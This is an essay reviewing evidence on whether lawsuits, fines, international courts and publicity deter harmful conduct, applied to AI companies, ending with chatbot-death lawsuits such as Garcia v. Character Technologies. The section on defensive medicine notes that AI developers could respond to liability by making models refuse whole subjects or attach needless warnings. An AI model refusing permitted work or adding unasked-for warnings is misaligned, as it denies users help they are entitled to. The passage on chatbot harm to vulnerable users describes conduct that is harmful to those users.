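One reason for discounting delayed penalties is specific to AI. Some people who build frontier models expect AI to change the world within a few years at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. An executive who believes this may doubt that a court judgment five years away will matter. By then the company could be so rich that the damages are trivial, a government could have taken it over, or a catastrophe could have left no working courts.

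If h is the chance each year that something makes the penalty irrelevant, the company multiplies the discounted threat by (1 − h)^t, where t is the delay in years. The patient company discounts at 10% and values the threat at $186 million. If its leaders think h is 20%, the threat is worth about $61 million to them, and they launch early. Even if interest cancelled the ordinary discounting, the threat would be worth $98 million, still slightly less than the gain.

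Short timelines could weaken the threat of liability and also increase what a company gains by hurrying. A company that expects the first developer of transformative AI to dominate its rivals may value a few months' lead at far more than $100 million.

This argument depends on what executives believe, and public predictions are an unreliable guide to that because a company may make bold ones to attract investors. Executives who expect enormous changes may also take the dangers more seriously and so test more, though this would be caution rather than deterrence. Wealth also doesn't always make a penalty trivial. A fine set as a percentage of revenue grows with the company, and a court order to stop releasing models would hurt a company most if it thought it was about to beat its competitors.

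Weil's compulsory insurance would largely avoid the problem if the insurer did not share the leaders' expectations. An insurer that discounted at 10% would charge about $186 million more up front to cover the early launch, so the company would choose to test, whatever its leaders expected the world to look like in five years.

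## Do international criminal courts deter?

International criminal courts are one of the hardest tests of whether late and uncertain punishment deters. The International Criminal Court (ICC), which opened in The Hague in 2002, tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. It has no police and relies on governments to arrest its suspects, some of whom lead those governments. It has charged about forty people, according to *Justice v. The Terminator*, a recent conference paper by Jo, Simmons and Park. The court issued its first warrant for one of them, the Congolese militia leader Bosco Ntaganda, in 2006 and convicted him in 2019. Even at a 10% annual discount rate, a delay that long would cut the weight of a penalty by more than two-thirds.

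If international criminal courts deter anyone, lawsuits could plausibly do more to deter companies, because companies have offices and bank accounts that a court can reach. Lawsuits might still work even if international criminal courts deter nobody.

### Jo and Simmons's study

*Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, by the political scientists Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons (2016), was the first systematic attempt to measure the court's effect. The study covered 264 rebel groups and 101 states that had gone through at least one civil war since 1945. Its data ran from 1989 to 2011, covering 13 years before the court opened and ten years after. Jo and Simmons counted the civilians whom government forces or rebels killed intentionally each year, using a dataset based on media reports. The dataset leaves out people who died in crossfire and generally includes only cases with at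 least 25 deaths.

They measured the threat of prosecution in three ways. The first was whether a state had ratified the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the ICC, as 52 of the 101 had. The second was a three-year average of the number of examinations, investigations and arrest warrants the ICC prosecutor had recently announced worldwide. The third was a score from 0 to 3 for how far each state had written international crimes into its own law. Domestic law matters because the ICC takes a case only when national courts are unwilling or unable to handle it properly.

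The model predicts that a government that had ratified the Rome Statute would kill about 53 civilians for every 100 killed by an otherwise similar government that had not. It also predicts that one more ICC action a year would reduce 100 civilian deaths by government forces to 57, and that each step of domestic legal reform would reduce 100 to 61. Rebels did not seem to respond to ratification or to changes in domestic law, but one more ICC action a year was associated with 83 civilian deaths by rebels instead of 100.

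Fear of a trial may explain only part of this. Jo and Simmons also describe "social deterrence", in which leaders hold back because they could lose aid, allies or public support. Foreign aid was associated with less killing mainly in states that had ratified the treaty. In those states, each additional human rights organisation was associated with three to six fewer deaths, compared with almost no difference elsewhere. Jo and Simmons concluded that the court can deter some governments, as well as rebel groups that want legitimacy, such as separatists. They estimated that well-disciplined separatist groups killed 18% fewer civilians after the court opened than they would have before.

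### What the correction changed

Jo and Simmons (2017) published a correction to *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* after the political scientist Michael Broache discovered duplicate entries in their rebel data. The table below converts the original and corrected results into predicted deaths, starting from 100 in each case.

| Change | Deaths caused by governments | Deaths caused by rebels, original | Deaths caused by rebels, corrected |
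|---|---|---|---|
| State ratifies the treaty | 53 | No clear effect | About 171 |
| One more ICC action a year | 57 | 83 | About 89 |
| One step of domestic legal reform | 61 | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The results for governments did not change. The effect of ICC actions on rebels shrank and became only marginally significant. Ratification was now associated with more killing by rebels, possibly because governments join the court when rebels are most violent, hoping it will prosecute the rebels.

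The claim about rebels who want legitimacy is the weakest part of the study. Jo and Simmons acknowledged that the result for disciplined separatists was not statistically significant before or after the correction, so it could easily be due to chance.

### Did the court change governments, or did milder governments join?

The political scientists Jack Snyder and Leslie Vinjamuri disputed the results for governments on the website openGlobalRights. They argued that a regime that thinks it may need atrocities to survive has a good reason not to ratify, while one that plans none loses nothing by ratifying. Libya, Sri Lanka, Sudan and Syria, none of which had joined the court, all committed large-scale atrocities in these years. Ratifying states might therefore have killed fewer people even if the court had never opened. Jo and Simmons had acknowledged that in many of these states the killing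 declined in the year or so before ratification.

Snyder and Vinjamuri also thought any real effect was far smaller than the 60% reduction reported in an early draft. The published figure for ratification is 47%, but the same objection applies.

Jo and Simmons had tried to deal with this problem by controlling for how democratic each state was, whether it was at war, how strong its legal system was and how many civilians the rebels were killing. They also controlled for each state's past use of trials, truth commissions, amnesties and peacekeepers, as signs of its existing commitment to justice or peace. Finally, they matched ratifying states with similar states that had not ratified. The results were much the same each time, though Jo and Simmons conceded that matching cannot remove unmeasured differences.

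The critics' argument is stronger. The most important factor is whether a ruler expects to need violence soon, and no dataset records that. Ratification is also the weakest test of whether the threat of prosecution deters, since a state can join a treaty without anyone in it expecting a trial.

The result for ICC actions avoids this problem, because no single government decides how many investigations the prosecutor opens around the world. But the count is the same for every country in a given year, so its effect is hard to separate from the effects of anything else that was changing worldwide.

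Studies of single countries can help show whether the International Criminal Court deters. In *Deterring Atrocities*, Jo and Simmons (2017) describe a study of Uganda that found the army and the rebel Lord's Resistance Army both killed fewer civilians after the court acted. Snyder and Vinjamuri attributed the rebels' restraint to military defeats and the loss of a refuge in Sudan, and noted that the rebels resumed killing once they had regrouped in Congo. Jo and Simmons reply that the effect remains after accounting for the army having largely driven the rebels out of Uganda, but this does not fully address the renewed killing in Congo.

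Jo and Simmons wrote in an openDemocracy article, *Running the numbers on ICC deterrence*, that there was just enough evidence to justify supporting the International Criminal Court (ICC), but not enough to think that it could deter without substantial outside help.

### Ending wars, stopping repeat offenders and preventing new crimes

Researchers often disagree about whether international criminal courts deter because they ask different questions. In *Searching for Deterrence at the International Criminal Court*, Dancy (2017) separates three possible effects: ending an ongoing war, stopping people who have already committed atrocities from committing more, and preventing wars and atrocities in general. The court could have one of these effects without having another.

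The political scientist Alyssa Prorok studied civil wars in 48 countries during the International Criminal Court's first eleven years and found no evidence that its involvement helped to end them. Her Just Security article, *International Criminal Court Intervention in Civil Wars*, explains that a leader who comes out of hiding to negotiate is easier to arrest, and that the prosecutor does not honour amnesties. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army, stayed away from the signing of a peace deal in 2008 because he feared arrest. But Prorok found that the court lengthened wars only when leaders faced little risk of punishment at home. A leader who expects enemies to execute him may even prefer detention in The Hague. The Congolese rebel leader Bosco Ntaganda walked into the US embassy in Rwanda in 2013 and asked to be sent to the court, apparently because rivals in his own group threatened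 his life.

Longer wars can involve fewer atrocities. *The Double Bind of International Justice* (Kim, 2026) examines rebels who operate from foreign bases. Rebels who risked prosecution only in the host country tended to make peace sooner but killed more civilians, which Kim attributes to a wish to strengthen their bargaining position. Those who risked prosecution both there and at home fought longer but killed fewer civilians, apparently to avoid attention.

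The evidence on stopping existing offenders is more encouraging but very uneven. *International Punishment, Expression, and Atrocity Prevention* (Dancy, 2024) reviews two decades of it. In Libya in 2011, violence against civilians dropped soon after the court issued statements and warrants. Kenya's decision to join the court made little difference, but killings there declined after the court opened an investigation. In Congo, the 2012 conviction of the militia leader Thomas Lubanga coincided with more atrocities and more recruitment of children, while Ntaganda's surrender a year later coincided with fewer atrocities. One study found that the court deters African rebels but not governments, roughly the reverse of what Jo and Simmons found.

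The worst case is Darfur, in western Sudan. LSE (2021) reports that civilian deaths rose more than fivefold when the court issued its first arrest warrants, which named a government official and a militia leader. Sudan refused to cooperate, and its ally China was ready to veto any action by the UN Security Council. Later stages of the case seem to have reduced the violence.

Earlier tribunals, which the UN set up for particular conflicts, also had mixed results. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia already existed when Bosnian Serb forces carried out the Srebrenica massacre in 1995. Suspects began to worry around 1997, when arrests became more common, and Dancy thinks the tribunal did more to deter crimes in later years.

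Dancy also ran his own analysis of all countries from 1989 to 2020. Ratification had no significant effect, but once the ICC prosecutor opened an investigation in a country, about 370 fewer civilians died there each year, seven times the average number of such deaths per country.

That figure is probably too high. Prosecutors open investigations where the killing is worst, and killing often falls after an exceptionally bad year regardless of what a court does. Dancy excluded Rwanda's 1994 data for a similar reason. The UN created its Rwandan tribunal just after the genocide, so including that year would have made international courts look enormously effective.

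Dancy found no general deterrence. Worldwide, more trials were associated with more killing, while longer and more numerous sentences were associated with less. He argues that sentences come too late to frighten anyone and must work by teaching people what the world condemns. But trials and sentences accumulate together over the years, and their effects in his global model are similar in size and opposite in direction, so the model may be unable to separate them.

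### When leaders can still avoid a trial

Jo and Simmons find it odd that critics call the court too weak to deter anyone but also say that fear of it keeps leaders fighting. A study of Venezuela suggests how both claims could be true.

In September 2018, six countries asked the ICC prosecutor to investigate Nicolás Maduro's government. *Effective Threat, Ineffective Action* (Alleyne and Morales-Arilla, 2026) analysed 14,590 killings by Venezuelan security forces between 2016 and 2024. At the time of the request, killings by forces under the president's command dropped by about 32%, from roughly 36 a week to 25. Killings by local forces did not change significantly. In December 2020, the prosecutor took the more serious step of formally concluding that the government had probably committed crimes against humanity, but no similar drop followed.

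Alleyne and Morales-Arilla think that in 2018 the government could still hope to avoid a trial by killing fewer people. In 2019 it used intense repression to survive an opposition challenge. By the end of 2020 its leaders expected a trial only if they lost power, so the safest course was to keep power by any means.

This explanation makes sense, but the data also fit other explanations. By December 2020, the national forces were killing only about seven people a week, so there was much less room for a further drop. That low rate is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the government had given up on restraint. The 2018 result is stronger because the change occurred only in the forces most exposed to the ICC, and tests on dates six months earlier and later showed no similar change.

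### Trials in national courts

National courts can arrest people, so their threat of trial should be more credible than that of international courts. Jo and Simmons cite work by Hunjoon Kim and Kathryn Sikkink that links human rights prosecutions to better treatment of citizens in countries moving away from authoritarian rule. In Jo and Simmons's own data, states with more experience of trials and truth commissions killed fewer civilians. Here too, a country able to prosecute its former rulers has usually already begun to reform, which could explain much of the improvement.

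Some of the ICC's benefit may come from prompting national trials. Dancy and a co-author found that its investigations lead to more human rights prosecutions in national courts. In *Threats and Commitments*, Bates (2025) examined 832 agreements from civil-war peace talks between 2002 and 2019. Only 39 promised domestic trials or ruled out amnesty for the worst crimes, but ICC involvement made the odds of such a promise about seven times greater. Negotiators apparently hoped that domestic trials would help them avoid prosecution by the ICC.

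When Bates left out Colombia, the effect of an examination or investigation was no longer significant, but the effect of arrest warrants and later stages was significant. Leaders in Colombia and Sudan also differed in how willing they were to keep their promises. Even so, Bates found that promises made partly for show later constrained the leaders.

### How AI companies compare with these defendants

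An AI company has more to lose from an accusation than most armed groups do, because it needs customers, investors, skilled staff and the legal right to operate. Jo and colleagues find that ICC warrants modestly reduced killing by militant groups whose outside support was already weak, while groups with secure support had little reason to change. Ntaganda's last group, M23, lost Rwanda's backing around the time he surrendered. By the same reasoning, an accusation should worry a start-up that is looking for investors more than a rich company whose customers cannot easily leave.

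Social pressure depends on outsiders knowing what happened. Journalists can count the victims of an atrocity, but if an AI company shortens a safety test and no harm follows, there may be nothing for anyone to report. The research on tribunals therefore offers little guidance on whether accountability deters decisions that stay hidden.

A commander who fears prosecution can order soldiers to stop shooting civilians, but an AI executive who fears liability may not know which fault in a model will hurt someone. The ICC can also send individuals to prison, while most cases against AI developers so far could only cost a company money.

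A company or government that expects AI to give it a decisive advantage over everyone else might behave more like a wartime leader who expects to win and never face a judge. Suppose a company must pay $10 billion for harm it has already caused, unless it becomes too powerful for any court to control. It has a 10% chance of becoming that powerful if it works carefully and a 30% chance if it races. Racing therefore cuts its expected penalty from $9 billion to $7 billion. Doubling the penalty would give the company more reason to race, because racing would then save it $4 billion instead of $2 billion.

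This applies only to a company that can no longer avoid the penalty by behaving well. A heavier penalty still gives a company that has not yet done the harm a reason to be careful. This is an argument for reducing penalties for companies that stop and report a problem early, so that they always have something to gain from doing so.

The comparison fits governments better than companies. However rich a company becomes, it has premises and staff in a country with police, and it would probably need that country's protection to escape the courts. A government that runs its own AI programme already controls the police. A company that its government considers vital to national security could fall between the two.

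### No tribunal for AI

No international tribunal exists to judge how companies or governments develop and use AI. The ICC could try an AI executive for war crimes, for example, but not for rushing a product launch.

A new tribunal would face the same enforcement problem. Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, and neither country has joined the ICC. In 2025 the US government imposed sanctions on several of the court's judges and its chief prosecutor over investigations of American and Israeli officials, as Just Security recounts. A tribunal for AI might do more by copying the ICC's rule that national courts go first. A government that wanted to keep its companies out of an international court would then have a reason to investigate them itself. But only governments that had accepted the tribunal's authority or had some other reason to fear it would have this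 incentive.

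## Do lawsuits, fines and publicity make organisations safer?

Researchers know more about how lawsuits affect doctors than about how they affect anyone else. About 31% of American physicians have been sued for malpractice, according to *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), a review of more than 100 findings on laws that limit such suits. States have changed these laws many times over the last forty years, and hospitals record what happens to their patients, so researchers can check whether patients do worse when doctors have less to fear from lawsuits.

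### Medical malpractice

Most of the research has found no sign that lawsuits, fines or publicity make organisations safer. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020), published in the medical journal JAMA, reviewed 37 American studies from 1990 to 2019. Each study compared a measure of the threat of a lawsuit, such as the number of paid claims, the price of malpractice insurance or a state's limits on damages, with a measure of how well patients fared. Several studies looked at more than one outcome, so they appear in more than one row of the table.

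| Outcome | Studies | No evidence that liability helps | Some evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childbirth care | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths, outside childbirth | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable hospital stays | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as surgical complications and patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Much of the evidence in the last column is very weak. One study of childbirth ran 56 statistical tests. Two of them linked more lawsuits to better results for babies, and one linked more lawsuits to worse results. Even if lawsuits had no effect, about three of the 56 tests would be significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Another study found that doubling a county's malpractice awards per person was associated with a 2% fall in deaths from all causes. Mello and colleagues call that surprisingly large, since medical injuries cause only a small fraction of deaths.

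These studies could also miss a real effect, because careless doctors attract more lawsuits. Places with many claims may therefore have worse care even if the threat of claims makes every doctor there more careful. In *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, an editorial published with the review, Sage and Underhill point out that 21 of the 37 studies used measures with this problem, such as the number or cost of claims.

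Nearly all the studies compared more liability with less, and only one compared liability with none. It looked at American military doctors, whose active-duty patients cannot sue over their treatment but whose other patients can. The patients who could not sue were no more likely to die, return to hospital or suffer a preventable injury. This is the strongest evidence against the view that malpractice suits make care safer. It isn't conclusive, because doctors who learn careful habits from treating patients who can sue probably keep those habits with patients who can't.

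### Five states that capped damages

The best evidence on the other side is Zabinski and Black's *The deterrent effect of tort law* (2022). Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped non-economic damages, the money juries award for pain and suffering. Zabinski and Black measured how the rate of preventable injuries in those states' hospitals changed after the caps, then subtracted the change over the same years in states that had not adopted a cap, which should cancel out any nationwide trend. They identified the injuries from hospital billing records, using a standard list that includes blood clots after surgery and accidental cuts.

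Injuries rose in the states with caps. Nora Freeman Engstrom's 2015 review of an early draft, for the legal website Jotwell, puts the increase at 10% to 15% for a broad range of injuries, compared with 26 other states. In a 2018 draft that Mello and colleagues examined, about 16 more patients in every 10,000 had at least one of the listed injuries. Deaths did not clearly rise. Care got worse gradually, which could be why studies that looked only at the first year or two after a reform had missed the decline.

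These results are unlikely to be due to chance. In the 2018 draft, 62 of 93 tests on non-fatal injuries outside childbirth pointed to deterrence, when chance would have produced about five significant results. Many of those tests overlapped, so there are far fewer than 62 separate findings. The bigger weakness is that only five states adopted caps, and Zabinski and Black concede that something else may have changed in those states' hospitals at about the same time.

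Courtemanche and Garuccio, who had the published version of this paper, still conclude that caps on non-economic damages have not generally harmed patients. A hospital association paid for their review, but the more important problem is that they give similar weight to very different outcomes. Outside childbirth, some of the studies with stronger designs found that caps made no difference to deaths from heart disease or deaths after a hospital stay, and two found improvements. Harm appeared in the two studies that came closest to counting medical mistakes, which were Zabinski and Black's and one that found more deaths from medical and surgical complications. Most people who die in hospital die of the condition that brought them there, so a change in the number of mistakes could easily be too small to show in the overall death rate.

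Malpractice suits most likely prevent some injuries but few deaths, which is a small benefit given the number of lawsuits.

### Why the threat barely reaches doctors

Engstrom reports that only about 2% of patients whom a doctor negligently injures ever sue, and that one in six people with a good claim gets nothing. A negligent injury therefore has less than a 2% chance of leading to a payment, and when it does, an insurer usually pays rather than the doctor.

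The insurer could pass the cost back by charging careless doctors more. Mello and colleagues say this seldom happens, because any one doctor faces too few claims for an insurer to tell bad luck from bad practice. However, a paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that high-risk doctors do pay higher premiums, and that insurers supervise them and occasionally refuse to cover them. Both could be true if insurers single out the few doctors with terrible records and charge everyone else in a specialty about the same. For most doctors, the harm from a lawsuit would then be the stress, the lost time and the damage to their reputation.

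Doctors also know little about the law. Sage and Underhill write that doctors' beliefs about lawsuits come mostly from rumours, anecdotes and interest groups' campaigns, and barely respond to actual differences in legal risk. A state can make suing much harder without its doctors noticing. Sage and Underhill therefore think the JAMA review may have pushed its overall result towards zero by pooling subtle legal changes with other measures of risk. For example, if one severe cap raises injuries by 10% and nine small procedural reforms do nothing, the average effect is 1%, which few studies could distinguish from zero.

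*Does Malpractice Liability Promote Patient Safety?* (Saks and Landsman, 2022) describes several such obstacles to detecting any effect on safety. Similarly, Courtemanche and Garuccio note that a study in their review with no significant result may have found no effect or may have been too imprecise to detect one.

Careful doctors may still be sued, since some patients bring claims with little or no merit, while many injured patients never sue. This narrows the gap between what careful and careless defendants should expect to pay, as happens when juries judge AI companies in hindsight. Doctors also have strong reasons to be careful besides the threat of lawsuits, so that threat may have done little to make them more careful.

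### Defensive medicine

Doctors do respond to liability, but often in ways that don't help patients. In many surveys, physicians admit to defensive medicine, which means ordering tests and treatments mainly to avoid blame. In the study of military doctors, patients who could not sue got fewer diagnostic tests and cost less to treat in hospital, and their results were no worse. The threat of a lawsuit had apparently led doctors to order more tests without making patients safer.

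The evidence elsewhere is more mixed. After states capped damages, doctors performed fewer heart procedures and prescribed fewer antibiotics, but one study found that spending on scans rose. Courtemanche and Garuccio found no clear overall effect of caps on diagnostic testing, which is surprising if unnecessary tests are the classic form of defensive medicine.

Doctors can also protect themselves by avoiding risky operations or patients. AI developers could do much the same by making their models refuse too often, as Ramakrishnan fears. A company can cheaply add a warning to every answer or make a chatbot refuse whole subjects, and either will look responsible to a jury. It is much more expensive to find out why the chatbot behaves badly after a hundred hours of conversation with one lonely user. If AI companies respond to lawsuits as doctors have, they will add plenty of warnings and refusals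 but do little to investigate such failures.

### Changing what the law expects

Caps on damages limit how much a negligent doctor's victims can collect without changing what counts as negligence. In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, Frakes and Jena (2014) thought that the definition of negligence might matter more than the caps.

American courts have usually judged doctors by what other doctors customarily do, so the profession sets its own standard. Many states once judged doctors only by the customs of their own area, so a doctor in a place with poor care could meet the legal standard by providing poor care. Between 1979 and 2005, more than a dozen states replaced this rule with a national standard. The change raised the legal standard where care had been worse than average and arguably lowered it where care had been better.

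Frakes and Jena used hospital discharge records to compare how the two kinds of reform affected the same measures of quality. The figures below are from the versions of their analysis with the most statistical controls. A minus sign means fewer bad outcomes.

| Outcome | After a cap on damages | After a national standard, in states with poor care |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital deaths from selected conditions | −3.8% | −9.0% |
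| Hospital stays that good outpatient care could have prevented | −1.0% | −22.3% |
| Serious injuries to mothers in childbirth | 0.0% | −28.6% |
| Preventable complications of delivery | +4.2% | −42.0% |

None of the changes after caps was statistically significant. The improvements after the new standard were large, and nearly all of them were significant.

On most measures, states with unusually good results did not slip back towards the average, which they should have done if states with unusually bad results had improved only because extreme results tend not to last. Frakes and Jena also found no sign that the poor performers had begun catching up before the law changed. In the journal version of the paper, Frakes and Jena (2016) conclude more cautiously that quality "may improve" when the law holds doctors to a higher standard.

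Some doctors may have changed their practice because they learned from a national standard that their local habits were out of date, rather than because they feared lawsuits. Frakes and Jena lean towards this explanation, since doctors in states where practice was already better kept it up after the law stopped requiring it.

This bears on Weil's complaint that a court would ask only whether an AI developer had done the usual testing. If the usual testing is poor, making negligent developers pay more would not help much, because a developer could test poorly without being negligent.

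### Car accidents

Drivers might be easier to deter than doctors, because causing a crash usually does raise a driver's insurance premium. In the 1970s several places adopted no-fault insurance, which lets people injured on the road claim compensation without suing the driver who hit them. If liability makes people drive more carefully, crashes should have increased afterwards.

Engstrom counts nearly a dozen studies of whether road deaths rise when no-fault laws restrict lawsuits over car accidents, with mixed results. Some researchers found a marked rise in New Zealand and Quebec, which abolished such lawsuits most completely. Others, using data from American states and more sophisticated statistics, found no effect. Both could be right, since many American no-fault laws still allow lawsuits over serious injuries and so removed less of the threat. But as with doctors, the threat of a lawsuit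 is only one of many reasons to be careful. Drivers also fear death, injury, the police and higher premiums.

### Fines and inspections for companies

Doctors and drivers are individuals, and most of them mean no harm. A company that saves money by ignoring a safety rule is closer to the calculating offender in Becker's model.

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 estimates from 58 studies of attempts to deter corporate crime. It defined corporate crime as any illegal act by a company, or by its staff on its behalf, from price-fixing to pollution. It sorted the attempts into new laws, punitive sanctions such as fines and prosecutions, regulatory policy such as inspections, and combinations of these.

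Neither new laws nor punitive sanctions on their own had a significant effect on companies. Regulatory policy did, but not in every type of study. Only combinations of measures consistently reduced offending among both companies and individuals. Schell-Busey and colleagues recommend regular inspections that include some cooperation or education, backed by other measures.

The evidence for that conclusion, which would support using both inspectors and lawsuits, is shaky. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the review, found that regulatory policy had a consistent effect only on individuals, with contradictory results for companies. It also found that studies with weaker designs tended to report more deterrence. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database, relied on this version when it rated corporate deterrence "Ineffective".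 The research organisation 3ie, which grades reviews, has high confidence in the 2014 version and low confidence in the 2016 one by Schell-Busey and colleagues.

These results also don't show that punishing companies is useless. Simpson and colleagues note that companies generally face a low risk of detection and that fines are often smaller than the harm. The studies therefore mostly tested small, unlikely penalties, which Becker's model also predicts would fail to deter. They provide little evidence about whether a $10 billion award would deter companies, because hardly any company has faced one.

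Fines may also matter most as part of an inspection. A draft of *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017) cites a study of American pollution rules which found that inspections ending in a fine substantially reduced violations across the state, while inspections without a fine had no detectable effect. Other companies saw from the fine that the regulator was serious, but only because an inspector had visited and found a violation, which fits Nagin's findings on certainty.

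### One press release and 210 inspections

Publicity can extend the deterrent effect of enforcement well beyond the organisations inspected. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety rules in the United States, has never had enough inspectors. In 2016, OSHA and its state equivalents inspected fewer than 1% of the eight million workplaces they cover.

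In 2009 OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above $40,000 in most regions or $45,000 in the rest. The releases named the company, listed its violations and went to local newspapers and the trade press. That April, a local paper covered a Georgia poultry plant the same day OSHA issued a release about it.

The published version of *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used OSHA's penalty cutoff for issuing press releases as a natural experiment. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, except that only the first gets a press release. OSHA had not made the cutoffs public, so companies had no reason to negotiate their penalties down to just below them. Johnson could therefore compare what happened afterwards at other workplaces near those penalised just above the cutoff with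 what happened near those penalised just below it.

After a press release about one workplace, others in the same industry within about three miles had 73% fewer violations, according to *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary from the journal's publisher, the American Economic Association. An ordinary inspection has a smaller effect, reducing later violations at the inspected workplace by up to 48%. Serious accidents also fell after press releases. Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to achieve what one press release did. His 2017 draft gave a deliberately cautious minimum of 40, which suggests how much the figure depends on the assumptions behind it, but even 40 inspections would take far more work than a press release.

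The improvement occurred only where unions were strong. Johnson measured union strength by the share of workers in the county who were in a union, and by whether the state had a "right-to-work" law, which weakens unions. Johnson argues that workers who read about a dangerous plant nearby ask harder questions about their own, and that employers listen if those workers have the power to cause trouble for them.

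Managers in places with weak unions read the same kind of news and faced the same agency, but they did not respond. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the news simply reminded managers that OSHA might fine them. Areas with strong unions may differ in other ways, such as having better local newspapers. Still, the pattern suggests that embarrassment alone does little, and that publicity works when it reaches people who can penalise the company.

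These press releases also depended on inspections, because each one reported specific violations that a government inspector had seen. Readers therefore had little reason to doubt them.

### Lost customers

A company can also lose business when the public learns what it has done. In the weeks after BP's huge oil spill in 2010, in which 11 workers died, the company's fuel sales and profit margins fell significantly, according to research that Johnson cites. These losses came before any court had ruled on the spill.

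The spill was highly visible, and drivers could easily punish BP by buying petrol elsewhere. Most corporate misconduct is harder to see, and the companies responsible are harder to avoid. A few weeks of lost sales also don't show that BP or any other oil company became more careful. A survey of 233 American manufacturers gives slightly more direct evidence. Managers who could recall more examples of other companies getting into trouble over pollution were more likely to say they had acted to reduce their own. But managers who already cared about pollution may have paid more attention to such news.

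### Lawsuits that lead to recalls

Lawsuits can make products safer even if they deter no one, by uncovering something that a regulator can act on. Mello and colleagues list this as one way malpractice suits could help patients, since a claim may reveal a departure from good practice to hospitals, insurers and officials. The clearest examples come from the car industry, where private lawyers' investigations have helped to start recalls, as Ramakrishnan notes.

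In one well-known case, a lawsuit helped expose a fault in General Motors' ignition switches. The switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. Federal safety officials had looked at crashes involving these cars and decided against a formal investigation. Then the parents of a woman who had died in a Chevrolet Cobalt sued, and an engineer working for them took apart an old switch and a newer one. He found that the company had changed the design without changing the part number, which had made the fault much harder to trace. In 2014 GM recalled about 2.6 million cars.

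If GM's records had been accurate, somebody might have found the fault years earlier. The lawsuit succeeded partly because the physical switches still existed and an outsider could compare them. An AI company can replace a model overnight, and unless it keeps a copy, nobody can examine the old one.

The information also has to reach someone with the power to use it. A car regulator can order a recall, but no American agency has a similar general power over AI models. A plaintiff who finds a dangerous fault in a chatbot can show it to a judge, a journalist or a state attorney general, but the attorney general may have to start a separate case to act on it. If the company settles first and the documents stay secret, the evidence may not reach any of them.

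Litigation can also lead people to hide mistakes. Many experts believe that fear of malpractice suits stops doctors from admitting errors and hospitals from learning from them. Some hospitals have tried to reverse this by telling patients promptly when something has gone wrong, investigating quickly and offering compensation if the care was poor. Mello and colleagues think that wider use of these programmes could strengthen deterrence, because more of the patients who deserve compensation would get it. An AI company could do the same for people its products harm, though victims of AI-assisted fraud may not know that AI was involved, whereas patients know which hospital treated them.

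### What AI companies have in common with these cases

Deterrence seems to work best when the penalty falls on whoever can prevent the harm, and on this count AI companies look easier to deter than doctors. Many of them carry little insurance against the harm their products do, so they would pay much of any judgment themselves. They also resemble hospitals more than individual doctors. Mello and colleagues would like to move malpractice liability from doctors to hospitals, which are sued more often, pay more of the cost themselves and can redesign how a whole department works. An AI developer can likewise retrain a model that millions of people use.

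The evidence so far supports that argument less strongly than the theory does. One study of nursing homes found that those with more malpractice claims against them did no better afterwards on any of nine measures of quality. Another found that nursing homes employed a higher proportion of registered nurses where claims were more common, but the difference was only about 2%.

Compulsory insurance, which Weil favours, could weaken the threat of lawsuits for AI companies, as malpractice insurance does for doctors. Even with decades of claims data, malpractice insurers struggle to set premiums that reflect how careless an individual doctor is, and AI insurers have far less data. Unless insurers inspect AI companies closely, much of the threat will be lost.

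What the law expects of AI companies is less clear. Doctors in the weaker states improved when the law held them to a standard that other doctors already met. No court has yet settled what reasonable care means for the developer of a frontier model, and California and New York require safety protocols but largely leave companies to write them. A court or legislature could hold all developers to the practice of the most careful one, which would probably help with ordinary harms such as a chatbot's treatment of suicidal users. It would help less with the gravest dangers, because no developer yet has a proven method for the others to copy.

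Nobody inspects AI companies the way OSHA inspects factories, and inspection is the element of deterrence that recurs most often in the research on corporate crime. Lawsuits might have to provide more of the deterrence for AI companies than they have in any of these industries.

AI companies do get publicity. Journalists follow the leading developers closely, and there are so few of these companies that each hears at once about a rival's troubles, whereas a factory owner had to be within about three miles of another factory to hear about its troubles. But reports about AI are often based on leaks that the company disputes, while OSHA's press releases were based on an inspector's findings. The 2024 reports about GPT-4o's hurried testing also didn't prevent similar reports about OpenAI the following spring.

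Publicity might have done more if the people who read those reports had been able to penalise the company. Users can switch to another chatbot, but they have little reason to do so over a danger that falls mainly on strangers. Employees have more power, because skilled AI researchers are scarce and losing a whole team to a rival would hurt a developer more than most fines. But they have less reason to use that power than the factory workers did. Workers who demand guardrails are protecting their own hands, while researchers who demand another month of testing are mostly protecting other people, and may own shares that would be worth more if the model came out on time.

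## What lawsuits and investigations have changed at AI companies

Families began suing chatbot makers in October 2024. Since then, these companies have added parental controls, barred children from some features and withdrawn a popular model. Deaths linked to chatbots are a fairly easy test of liability as a deterrent, because families can usually trace the harm to a product. If lawsuits don't make companies more careful in these cases, they are unlikely to do so for harms that victims cannot trace.

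### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a Florida teenager, started using Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, in April 2023. He killed himself in February 2024, aged 14. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, alleging that his intimate conversations with the app's chatbots had led to his death. Google had rehired the founders weeks earlier, in a deal that brought Character.AI $2.7 billion, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

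The company argued that free speech rights protected what its chatbots wrote. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output is speech, and let most of the case go ahead, including the claim that the app was a defective product. The ruling made similar suits against other chatbot makers more likely to succeed. In January 2026, ten months before the trial was due, the two sides told the court they had agreed to settle.

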